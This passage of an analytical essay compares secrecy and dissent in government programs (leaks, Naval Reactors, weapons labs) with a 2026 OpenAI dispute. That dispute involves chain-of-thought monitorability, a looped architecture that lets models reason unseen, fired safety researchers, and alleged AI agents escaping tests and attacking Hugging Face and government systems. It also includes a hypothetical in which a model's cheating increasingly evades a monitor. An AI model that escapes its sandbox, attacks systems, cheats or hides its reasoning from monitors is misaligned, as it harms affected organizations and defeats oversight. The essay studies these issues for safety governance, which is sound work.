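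Congress and the agencies then made sharing much easier. The State Department, for example, made many of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, a classified network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. One of them was Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 she gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She needed some of the Iraq reports for her job but had little need for cables from embassies around the world. She could read them anyway because the network checked only whether users had the right clearance.

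The cables embarrassed the government and exposed people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. But Robert Gates, then defense secretary, expected the consequences for foreign policy to be "fairly modest".

Wider sharing also did not guarantee that anyone would put the facts together. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and intelligence agencies had other information about the plot. A White House review found that analysts had access to the information but failed to connect it, much like the students in Stasser and Titus's experiments.

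The new culture contributed less to Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. He was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) who had worked as a systems administrator. People who maintain a computer system can often read what is on it, so formal compartments do little to stop them. Snowden gave journalists large numbers of secret files, many of them about surveillance. A congressional committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, and complained that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

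Snowden regarded his leak as a warning to the public. One program he revealed collected the telephone records of millions of Americans. A secret court had repeatedly approved it, and people who did not know that it existed could hardly challenge it. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program. The leak damaged legitimate secrets, but it also exposed this error.

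The government tightened its rules after each leak. The State Department cut SIPRNet off from its cable database in 2010, which also shut out people who had been using it properly. A presidential order in 2011 required agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA said it would require two administrators to be present for certain sensitive operations and planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%.

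Some of these measures restrict who may read a document, while others mainly restrict copying. A limit on bulk copying would have made Manning's leak of 250,000 cables much harder and barely hindered anyone's work, since analysts don't need to copy that many. It would not have stopped her from remembering and repeating a single secret.

### Comparing the failures

The repair that might have helped was usually much smaller than abolishing compartments.

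| What went wrong | Where | A small change that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shut out | Eagle Claw | Show the whole plan to a few cleared officers |
| Specialists kept from users | Eagle Claw | Send a weather officer to the pilots |
| Degraded channel | STS-27 | Get clearer images to the controllers, or give more weight to the crew's report |
| Lessons withheld from operators | RBMK | Explain the reason for the rod limit at every plant |
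| Facts left with another agency | September 11 | Give the FBI two names and the men's travel details |

Only the RBMK repair required telling many people. They would have learned how their own reactor could run out of control, which would presumably have embarrassed its designers more than it helped an enemy. In the other cases, telling a few more people would have been enough, so the risk of a leak would have risen only slightly. The reforms after 2001 went much further than passing two names to the FBI. Defenders of the reforms could reply that in January 2000 the CIA did not know which FBI agents would need those names, and that an agent with access to a shared database might have found them without waiting for anyone to send them.

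These changes are easy to identify in hindsight, but in 1980 the planners had to choose among dozens of possible precautions without knowing that dust would matter most. Adding a weather officer would have been a small change, but every other specialist could have made the same case for being included. That is a reason to prefer the independent reviewers, who could have looked at the whole plan and asked which specialists it needed.

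The record is also biased, because governments hold inquiries after failures. Every hostage rescue depends on secrecy, so every failed one will have involved it. Finding out whether secrecy makes failure more likely would require comparing secret operations that failed with those that succeeded, and many of the successes remain secret. There is also rarely an inquiry when a warning is lost but no harm follows. The record of leaks is similarly biased towards those that were noticed, since Manning and Snowden gave their documents to people who published them, while a competent spy tries to avoid detection.

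The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan is one success that did become public. It too depended on surprise, and few people knew about it beforehand. But the assault team had rehearsed on a full-size model of his compound, and the planners had sent extra helicopters. When one helicopter crashed at the compound, a spare carried out the men who had arrived in it.

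## Classified organizations designed to bring out dissent

The bin Laden raid was a single operation with a small team, whereas an AI developer has to keep secrets for years while thousands of people work on the projects involved. Three American organizations come closer to that situation: the Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, its nuclear propulsion program, and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. All three have done classified work for decades and have a reputation for frank internal criticism, though the evidence that they deserve it is uneven.

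### China Lake

During the Second World War, the California Institute of Technology and the Navy set up a station in the Mojave Desert to develop rockets. Its best-known product is the Sidewinder, a missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft. Westrum wrote a history of the missile, *Sidewinder* (2013, first published 1999). In a 2022 talk, *Generative Organization*, he calls the missile's development "a prime example of a generative system".

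The Navy had not asked for the Sidewinder missile and the Air Force did not want it, according to Invention & Technology. Westrum says the laboratory at China Lake had orders to test guided missiles, not develop them. Bill McLean, the physicist in charge, went ahead anyway with a small team, using the laboratory's own money and calling the work a fuze project. The Navy did not officially fund it until 1951. The designers, the pilots who fired the missiles and the managers all lived on the same remote base. A designer could ask a pilot about a failed shot soon after he landed, and the person who could approve a change was usually nearby. Westrum thinks the most important factor was that people there paid attention to what worked rather than what somebody else wanted to work.

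Acquisition Talk's *The damage to R&D caused by bureaucrats planning the creative process* (2021) reprints a letter from McLean to the deputy chief of naval operations. McLean complained that senior officers and the laboratory both saw a problem whole, but officials in between broke it into a great many parts that somebody then had to put back together. He was objecting to financial management rather than security, but General Groves had deliberately divided the Manhattan Project in much the same way. McLean's letter explains why an engineer might think that wasteful even if nothing went wrong.

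The main evidence that China Lake's methods worked is the missile. Westrum, who plainly admires the people who built it, says it was far cheaper than its rivals and performed much better in Vietnam. That suggests good engineering, but it doesn't show that warnings reached the people who needed them. Westrum also doesn't discuss secrecy in the talk, and the team disguised the missile from its own superiors. An AI developer would not want a team to train a forbidden model under a misleading name, even if the team's members talked freely to one another.

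### Naval nuclear propulsion

Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The program, often called Naval Reactors, is responsible for the reactors on American warships from design to disposal. Most of its technical requirements are classified. Rickover was notoriously harsh, and job candidates described being interviewed in a chair with shortened front legs. But he wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, and to do it in writing, because a weak argument is easier to spot on paper.

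NASA (2003) studied the program to learn from it. Headquarters had about 380 staff. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the admiral in charge, and there were generally no more than two technical levels below them. Including field offices and contractors, about 40 people reported directly to him. The heads of field offices, their technical assistants and the contractors' general managers wrote to him every two weeks. Many managers one level below the general managers wrote every four weeks.

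The admiral could therefore learn from an assistant about a problem that the assistant's boss had left out. Each writer also had to discuss the subject with the headquarters staff responsible for it, so the news reached both the admiral, who could order a repair, and people who knew how to fix the fault.

Technical decisions went through a longer procedure. Suppose one of the program's two laboratories wanted to change a valve:

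1. The laboratory wrote a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. It had to record any dissenting opinion and explain why it had not followed it. The author was expected to send copies to everyone with an interest, including people at the other contractor.
2. An engineer at headquarters collected comments and wrote a reply. Before sending it, he circulated it to the colleagues who had to agree and to others who only needed to know. The admiral got a copy on pink paper and could put the reply on hold.
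3. Anyone who received a copy just for information could ask for someone to be added to the list of people who had to agree.
4. Each reviewer checked whether the change was sound in their own field and whether it was suitable overall.
5. If the engineers and their section heads could not agree, the objectors wrote a dissent. The admiral discussed it with them, then either ordered more analysis or made a decision.

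The third step partly solves the problem of not knowing in advance who will need a fact. The engineer guesses who should be involved, and people who see the draft can correct the guess. This only works if he is free to circulate the draft fairly widely. In a company with strict compartments, the person who would notice a missing name might never see the list.

If nobody dissented, managers had to look for objections themselves. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. When crews tested a new reactor, representatives of the shipyard, the laboratory, the ship and the local field office had to make decisions unanimously. Those monitoring the plant could stop an operation they thought unsafe.

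The program also collected reports of small failures. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors. Most concerned minor events such as blown fuses and loose wires. Other parts of the program also received such reports, which made possible what Westrum calls a global fix. The 1991 review is some of the best evidence that people in the program passed on bad news, because outsiders read the reports themselves.

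### The comparison with NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) held up the propulsion program as an example to NASA. The board's interviews showed that dissenting opinions had trouble reaching the top of NASA's hierarchy, even though the agency had an anonymous reporting system. The shuttle program was mostly unclassified by then. In this comparison, the more secretive organization was better at getting bad news to its leaders, but the board had picked it as a model of success.

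The board's main lesson was that NASA needed an independent technical authority, so that the people who set safety requirements and grant exceptions would not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. It thought Naval Reactors already worked this way, but NASA's own study found that technical authority at Naval Reactors sat inside the program. In this respect, Naval Reactors resembled the shuttle program more than it resembled SUBSAFE, the Navy's separate scheme for keeping submarines from flooding. The reactor safety section had no special veto, and its disputes went to the admiral like anyone else's.

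The two accounts are compatible if "independent" means independent of the project officer. An engineer could refuse to approve a change without fearing the officer whose ship the refusal would delay, but both of them worked for the admiral. If he was wrong, few people inside the program could overrule him. Outsiders did review some of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined the program's classified safety analyses for new reactor designs.

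By 2003 the program had run reactors for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Civilian power plants had by then accumulated roughly 11,000 reactor-years, with two famous accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At that rate, a fleet would have a 37% chance of running for 5,400 reactor-years without an accident, so the program's record is not conclusive. NASA noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and give their operators a long time to respond. Good design may explain as much of the record as open argument does, though open argument may have improved the design.

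Much of what outsiders know about the program's culture comes from the program itself. NASA's team learned most of it in a few meetings, and a Naval Reactors official signed the study to verify its description. The board's account closely follows the study.

In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a nuclear training site in South Carolina. The ring had operated undetected for at least seven years, despite the letters to the admiral, until a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

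### Strict hierarchy and open reporting

The program remained hierarchical despite these practices. A Department of Energy briefing lists centralized technical control of everything alongside prompt reporting of problems. Researchers who study such organizations have found this combination puzzling. *Culture and High Reliability*, from Talking About Organizations, explains that a technology too complicated for any small group to understand seems to call for central control, but whoever is closest to a fast-spreading failure has to stop it.

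In a 1995 article on nuclear submarines, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued that a strong culture, built on shared training and experience, supported the formal hierarchy and allowed commanders to delegate. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* reports similar delegation on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, where even men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

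An organization can give senior staff the last word and still let people of any rank speak. Naval Reactors had rigid procedures. For example, it banned official action by e-mail and required staff to write up any telephone call in which they exchanged official information. These rules must have slowed people down, but they also made it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had objected.

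The program both required dissent and taught it. It had never had a reactor accident of its own, so it studied other organizations' accidents. From 1996 to 2003 it put more than 5,000 of its people through a three-hour seminar on the *Challenger* disaster, based partly on Vaughan's book.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia is responsible for most of the other components. The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Since the last American nuclear test in 1992, designers have depended on computer models, smaller experiments and one another's criticism, because they can no longer settle an argument by testing a bomb.

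When one laboratory changes a warhead, designers from the other can examine the classified details and check the work with their own computer codes. They know enough to find a weak assumption, and professional rivalry gives them a reason to look for one. They resemble the cross-cleared reviewers in the hypothetical laboratory, but they also design weapons, so they can understand what they read more easily.

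A 2002 law requires each director of the three laboratories to assess every year whether the weapons in the nuclear stockpile are safe and reliable and whether a nuclear test is needed. Each director must also set up a red team, a group of experts who challenge the assessment, and include a summary of its findings in the report. The reports go to the secretaries of energy and defense, who may add comments but must forward the reports unchanged to the president. The president then sends them to Congress. The military commander of the nuclear forces submits a separate assessment by the same route.

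A dispute at Livermore in the 1980s shows the uses and limits of this rule. The laboratory was trying to develop an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. Edward Teller, one of the laboratory's founders, sent enthusiastic accounts of the laser's progress to senior officials, including President Reagan's science adviser. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program, thought the accounts misleading and drafted corrections. The laboratory's director would not let him send them, and Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985.

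Woodruff had the clearance, the expertise and a senior position, but his warnings had to go through his boss to reach Washington. The 2002 law would not have helped him much, because it stops a cabinet secretary from suppressing what the laboratory director writes but does not stop the director from suppressing a subordinate's warning. The propulsion program's letters from technical assistants are better in this respect.

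In 2015 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed these practices in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. The committee considered peer review of the nuclear designs generally healthy but was less satisfied with Sandia, which has no rival laboratory doing the same work. It also worried that designers had too little practice, because since the Cold War they had mostly maintained old weapons, and any design competitions had ended before anything was built. Reviewers who have never had to make a design work are likely to miss some of the ways it can fail. The committee recommended contests in which teams would develop a new design, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion.

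Outsiders cannot easily tell how many faults the reviews have caught, because the reviews are classified. As far as is publicly known, every yearly assessment has concluded that no nuclear test was needed, which nobody can fully check without a test.

### Shared features

The three organizations have four features in common, though China Lake had some of them only informally.

| | China Lake | Naval Reactors | Weapons laboratories |
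|---|---|---|---|
| Strong outer wall, few inner ones | Designers, pilots and managers shared a closed base | Engineers circulated drafts across sections and contractors | Designers can examine the rival laboratory's work |
| Reviewers who cross boundaries | No formal system | One laboratory reviewed the other's designs | Rival designers and red teams |
| A line to the top that skips managers | McLean wrote to senior officers, and the team ignored some orders | Regular letters and written dissents reached the admiral | Directors' reports reach the president unchanged |
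| A duty to state disagreement | A custom at most | Written into the procedure | Red teams must challenge the assessment |

Wartime Los Alamos, which was fenced off but held a weekly colloquium, had a similar design. These cases show that an organization can keep a great deal from outsiders while its own specialists argue freely. Need-to-know still applied inside, but the organizations interpreted it broadly enough for one engineer to comment on another's work. None of the cases shows that an organization with strict compartments throughout can still produce new ideas.

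That breadth can make it easier for an insider to steal secrets. Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the propulsion program, collected secrets about submarine reactors over several years and in 2020 offered them to a foreign government. He was caught because the letter he sent reached the FBI. He had passed the vetting and had a legitimate reason to see much of what he took.

### Whether AI developers could copy them

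These organizations could be open internally partly because of whom they employed. At the time of NASA's study, the admiral personally interviewed every candidate for an engineering job at headquarters. Those he chose committed to five years and spent six months at a reactor school. Many stayed for their whole careers, so an engineer who approved a poor solution could expect to still be there when it failed. AI developers hire quickly, often from abroad, and their vetting is weaker than the government's.

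But a company could vet only a small group of reviewers to that standard, pay them to stay, and give them time to learn how the different projects work. Los Alamos also suggests that candor doesn't require long service, since most of its staff had only recently arrived when the colloquium began. The laboratory had more trouble keeping its secrets, as Fuchs and Hall both passed information to the Soviet Union.

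State backing is harder to replace. Congress wrote the propulsion director's rank and eight-year term into law, as Bowman explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*. In May 2026, an admiral still approved the program's safety report, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) by Mueller, Gang and Petit. By contrast, a chief executive can quickly abolish a company's safety team. The government also protected its contractors from some commercial pressure. It paid the firms that ran the propulsion laboratories their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they had less to lose by reporting a problem that caused a delay.

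A company's board could imitate part of this by giving a head of safety a fixed term and insisting on seeing every written dissent unedited. It could also base the reviewers' pay on something other than launches. But a board under pressure from investors could reverse all these decisions, whereas an admiral's critics would need an act of Congress to reverse the equivalent rules. Legislators could make such rules binding on AI developers without classifying anything.

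Competition between AI companies is perhaps the biggest obstacle to copying the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore also compete, but the government owns both and is their only customer for warheads. A Livermore designer who learns something at Los Alamos can't take it to a rival company for higher pay. An OpenAI researcher who reviewed an unreleased Anthropic design would take valuable knowledge back to her own company, even if she tried not to use it. Staff can also change jobs, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

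A large developer could get some of the benefit by creating two teams of its own. The propulsion program did something similar when it made one laboratory the lead designer and the other the reviewer. The second team at an AI developer would need enough computing power to repeat important tests and enough experience of training models to understand the results. That would be expensive, and the two teams would still share a chief executive and probably many assumptions. Employees could also still leave, so the company would have to decide whether catching more faults was worth giving more of them secret information they could take elsewhere.

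Finally, these organizations had more time than AI developers have. The propulsion program introduced 27 reactor designs in its first 55 years, about one every two years, so its engineers could write down what they had learned and build it into the next set of requirements. AI developers release new models every few months, sometimes with faults that nobody has seen before. If they circulated every decision for agreement, a model might be obsolete before they had agreed on the decisions about it.

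In *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008) credit the US Navy with a "platform strategy" for its attack submarines, which allowed it to innovate in modules instead of changing everything at once. An AI developer could likewise keep its monitoring tools and security arrangements stable while it changed the model. The model itself would be harder to divide this way, because a change to its training can affect seemingly unrelated behavior.

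Some of these methods are fast. The propulsion program had a quicker procedure for urgent equipment problems, which still required a written record and all the necessary reviews. A letter every two weeks from staff below manager level would take each writer perhaps an hour, and it would be most useful when the technology was changing too fast for anyone to have written the rules.

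## Disputes over secrecy and safety warnings inside AI developers

Engineers in the Navy's propulsion program had a written procedure that set out who could see a draft and how to object to it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say the company never told them in writing what the information was. They had been warning that the company's models were becoming harder to monitor. Part of the cause was a design feature that OpenAI wanted to keep secret.

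### What the researchers wanted

Since late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this "chain of thought" to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well this reasoning shows what a model is doing and why. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators learned much of what happened from the agents' written reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

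Two of the three researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the researchers' position was hardly a dissenting one at the time.

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says he discussed it with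 a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

If so, the warning easily reached the top of the company, and this part of the case looks generative in Westrum's sense. But OpenAI could not make an industry-wide agreement alone. Balesni later wrote that the work required talking to third parties every day.

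Wang was also campaigning more broadly to slow down the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. She coined the term "pacing" for this, according to the three researchers' letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

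### Contacts with outside researchers

OpenAI had approved some of the contacts with outsiders. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it made Korbak the main technical contact. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the agents' logs, so dealing with Greenblatt became part of Korbak's job.

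Balesni says OpenAI also authorized him to discuss the monitorability proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The letter adds that he kept his managers informed throughout, according to Financial Express.

The disputed contacts include messages on Signal, an encrypted app that can automatically delete messages after a set time. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

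### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". He also said he was worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the three employees' chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

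The Journal first reported the story on 1 October. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve monitorability, and to continue supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones. They also wanted OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside organizations.

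OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns, and The Indian Express (2026) reprints its statement that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

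### Where the accounts differ

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information and broke policies more than once |
| Outside contacts | These were part of their jobs, and executives and board members knew of them | The three acted outside established procedures |
| Rules | The company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation | The policies were clear |
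| Reason for the dismissals | They had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | It could no longer trust them |

Both sides agree that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and that the three had openly raised safety concerns. They also agree, at least in public, on what the company should do next.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. The department didn't, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps OpenAI thinks Wang read more than she says, or objects to something she did with what she read. If her account is complete,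 her dismissal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Outsiders cannot check the contents of the deleted messages. The researchers cannot use them to show that they kept OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI would need other evidence to show that they didn't. It may have some, since it told reporters of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI has not published the details and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source. Even if that is true, one of the three could have mishandled information in another way.

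Both sides could also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule in good faith, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were a nuisance. One test would be whether the company treated other employees who did the same thing differently. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his former colleagues must use them, and disciplining only the critics would suggest selective enforcement. Balesni does not rule out an innocent explanation, and said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

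### A warning that contains the secret

The case is hard to judge partly because the researchers' concern was about model architecture. A language model usually passes information through a series of layers and then produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can use the same layers two or more times before it produces a token. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

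Such a model can do more of its thinking between written words, so its chain of thought may be shorter and less informative. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Looping may not be the only cause, since more capable models may need to write less.

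There was a safety argument for keeping looping secret as well as a commercial one. If an OpenAI employee had warned an outsider before September that the company's use of looping threatened monitorability, the warning would have revealed that OpenAI was using the technique. The outsider could have told a competitor, which might then have copied it. OpenAI would have lost an advantage, and there would have been another model that was hard to monitor.

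Balesni says he dealt with this by taking the secrets out of his proposal. That probably removed most of the risk, but even a proposal with no technical details can reveal something. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is building an opaque model. Suppose also that its staff would send him such a proposal 80% of the time if it was building one, and 20% of the time if it was not. After receiving the proposal, he should raise his estimate to 50%. Greenblatt presumably learned less than that from Balesni's proposal, since he had already written a similar one.

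A company can also disclose the effect of a design, or a limit on it, without explaining how it works. OpenAI's report on Astra disclosed the effect. Pachocki came close to giving a limit when he said that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers could agree on a limit on depth without describing their architectures. This would address many safety researchers' main worry, that future models will loop much more.

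But someone would have to check that companies kept to the ceiling, and they would need to see the architecture to do it. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. It told employees to share information with them, except about model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. METR could therefore learn that a model had become harder to monitor but might not find out why.

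A warning that contains a secret causes less trouble when shared inside a company. Pachocki could presumably discuss the design with Balesni without either of them revealing anything new, and he could influence whether OpenAI used it.

### Whether staff have stopped raising concerns

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell outside auditors what is going on. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm them in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi observes that people at OpenAI had not commented at all. Some may have kept quiet out of fear, and others because they didn't know what had happened.

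OpenAI employees used to criticize the company freely. Korbak once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni wrote publicly, while he worked there, that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. If staff now post such things much less often than they did before October, that would suggest they have become more cautious in public, though not necessarily in internal meetings.

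OpenAI could learn more from its own records, but the number of concerns that staff raise each month would be a poor measure of their willingness to speak up. If staff notice 100 problems in one month and report 60, then notice 150 in a later month and report 75, the number of reports rises by a quarter even though the share of problems reported falls from 60% to 50%. The number could also fall without anyone becoming more afraid. If the three researchers had raised a tenth of all concerns, it would drop by 10% when they left.

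Knowing who found each problem first would be more useful. If automatic monitoring or outsiders increasingly discovered faults that employees had already seen, employees were probably withholding warnings. The company could also check whether employees had begun to wait longer before reporting problems, or to report them anonymously. If the researchers are right, the change would be greatest in teams that work with outside organizations, so a similar change in every team would suggest another cause. OpenAI could ask an outsider to make these comparisons and publish the results without describing any of the concerns.

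The clear rules on outside contacts requested in the letter would help regardless of which side is right. For example, they might let staff discuss a model's behavior with METR, but not its architecture. OpenAI could issue these rules without reopening the three cases.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. All three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Balesni recalls hearing in his last week at the company that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

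### Warnings about weak security

An earlier dispute at OpenAI began with the opposite complaint, that the company was too careless with its secrets. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after the intrusion into OpenAI's Slack channels, he shared the memo with some board members, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV.

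OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking information, but that it was unclear what information.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. The alleged leak, he said, was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI had objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and had told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

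Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details from a document before showing it to outside researchers. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document and which line it objected to, so other people can judge whether the line was a secret worth protecting. Balesni and Korbak say they received no such explanation.

The memo was presumably sensitive too, since a list of a company's weaknesses would help a spy. But a board is supposed to oversee the company, and Aschenbrenner could warn it without telling any outsider. If he did receive a formal warning for warning the board, the need to protect secrets can hardly justify it.

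Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had also raised concerns about security with OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some employees came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check whether the changes were safe.

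OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly and invests heavily in security. It hired a new chief information security officer in October 2024, and it has restricted access to much of its sensitive work. Some of the warnings may therefore have had an effect, though a slow one. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and complaints that a company deals with promptly seldom make the news.

The case of the sleeping guards at the nuclear plant suggested that security suffers when staff can't raise concerns, and the same could happen at OpenAI. If Wang's account is right, she reported a security weakness when she asked IT to remove her access to the inbox. Colleagues who know how that ended may keep quiet about files they shouldn't be able to open.

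The leaders and the board had heard these security warnings, so compartmentalization did not block them. The case is closer to the neglected messengers of a bureaucratic organization, in the table of Westrum's types, than to anything that secrecy rules produce. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. Giving more people access to sensitive projects would not have made those leaders more willing to slow down.

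California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a broader version of this complaint. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, one of at least 80 incidents that his office describes. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes his statement, which blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. His office also accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from their tests, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The agents allegedly got into systems including government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has found similar problems, and that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

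Wider access to information might have helped a great deal if different teams at OpenAI each saw part of the evidence that agents had escaped and nobody put it together. But it would have helped little if employees noticed the escape and managers did nothing.

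## Reporting channels that protect both the warning and the secret

OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers was partly about how they had taken a concern outside the company. A company can avoid some such disputes by deciding in advance who may receive a warning and how much secret information it may include. Staff can send a report with the secret details removed, tell a reviewer who is cleared across compartments, use an anonymous internal line, write directly to the board, or make a protected disclosure to the government.

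### One finding and five recipients

Suppose the researcher in the opening example has now collected 200 cases of cheating by an older model and 200 by the new one. The monitoring tool caught 180 of the older model's cases but only 110 of the new one's, so the share it misses has risen from 10% to 45%. The cause is the new architecture, which, like Astra's, lets the model think more and write less. The company plans to release the model in six weeks. The project head has seen the figures and thinks a repair can wait until after the release.

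| Channel and recipient | What she could tell them | What she would leave out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized report to the colleague who built the tool | The figures, and that the model writes less than usual | The architecture and the project's name | Suggest repairs for her to test |
| Cross-cleared reviewer | Everything | Nothing | Recognize that the colleague's repair might apply |
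| Anonymous line to the compliance team | The figures, and the project head's decision | Her name, and details that would identify her | Check whether senior staff know |
| Direct line to the board | The figures, the release date, and what the company has told the public | How the architecture works | Delay the release |
| Protected disclosure to the state attorney general | The same, plus the architecture if it is needed to show a violation | Anything the case doesn't require | Investigate and sue |

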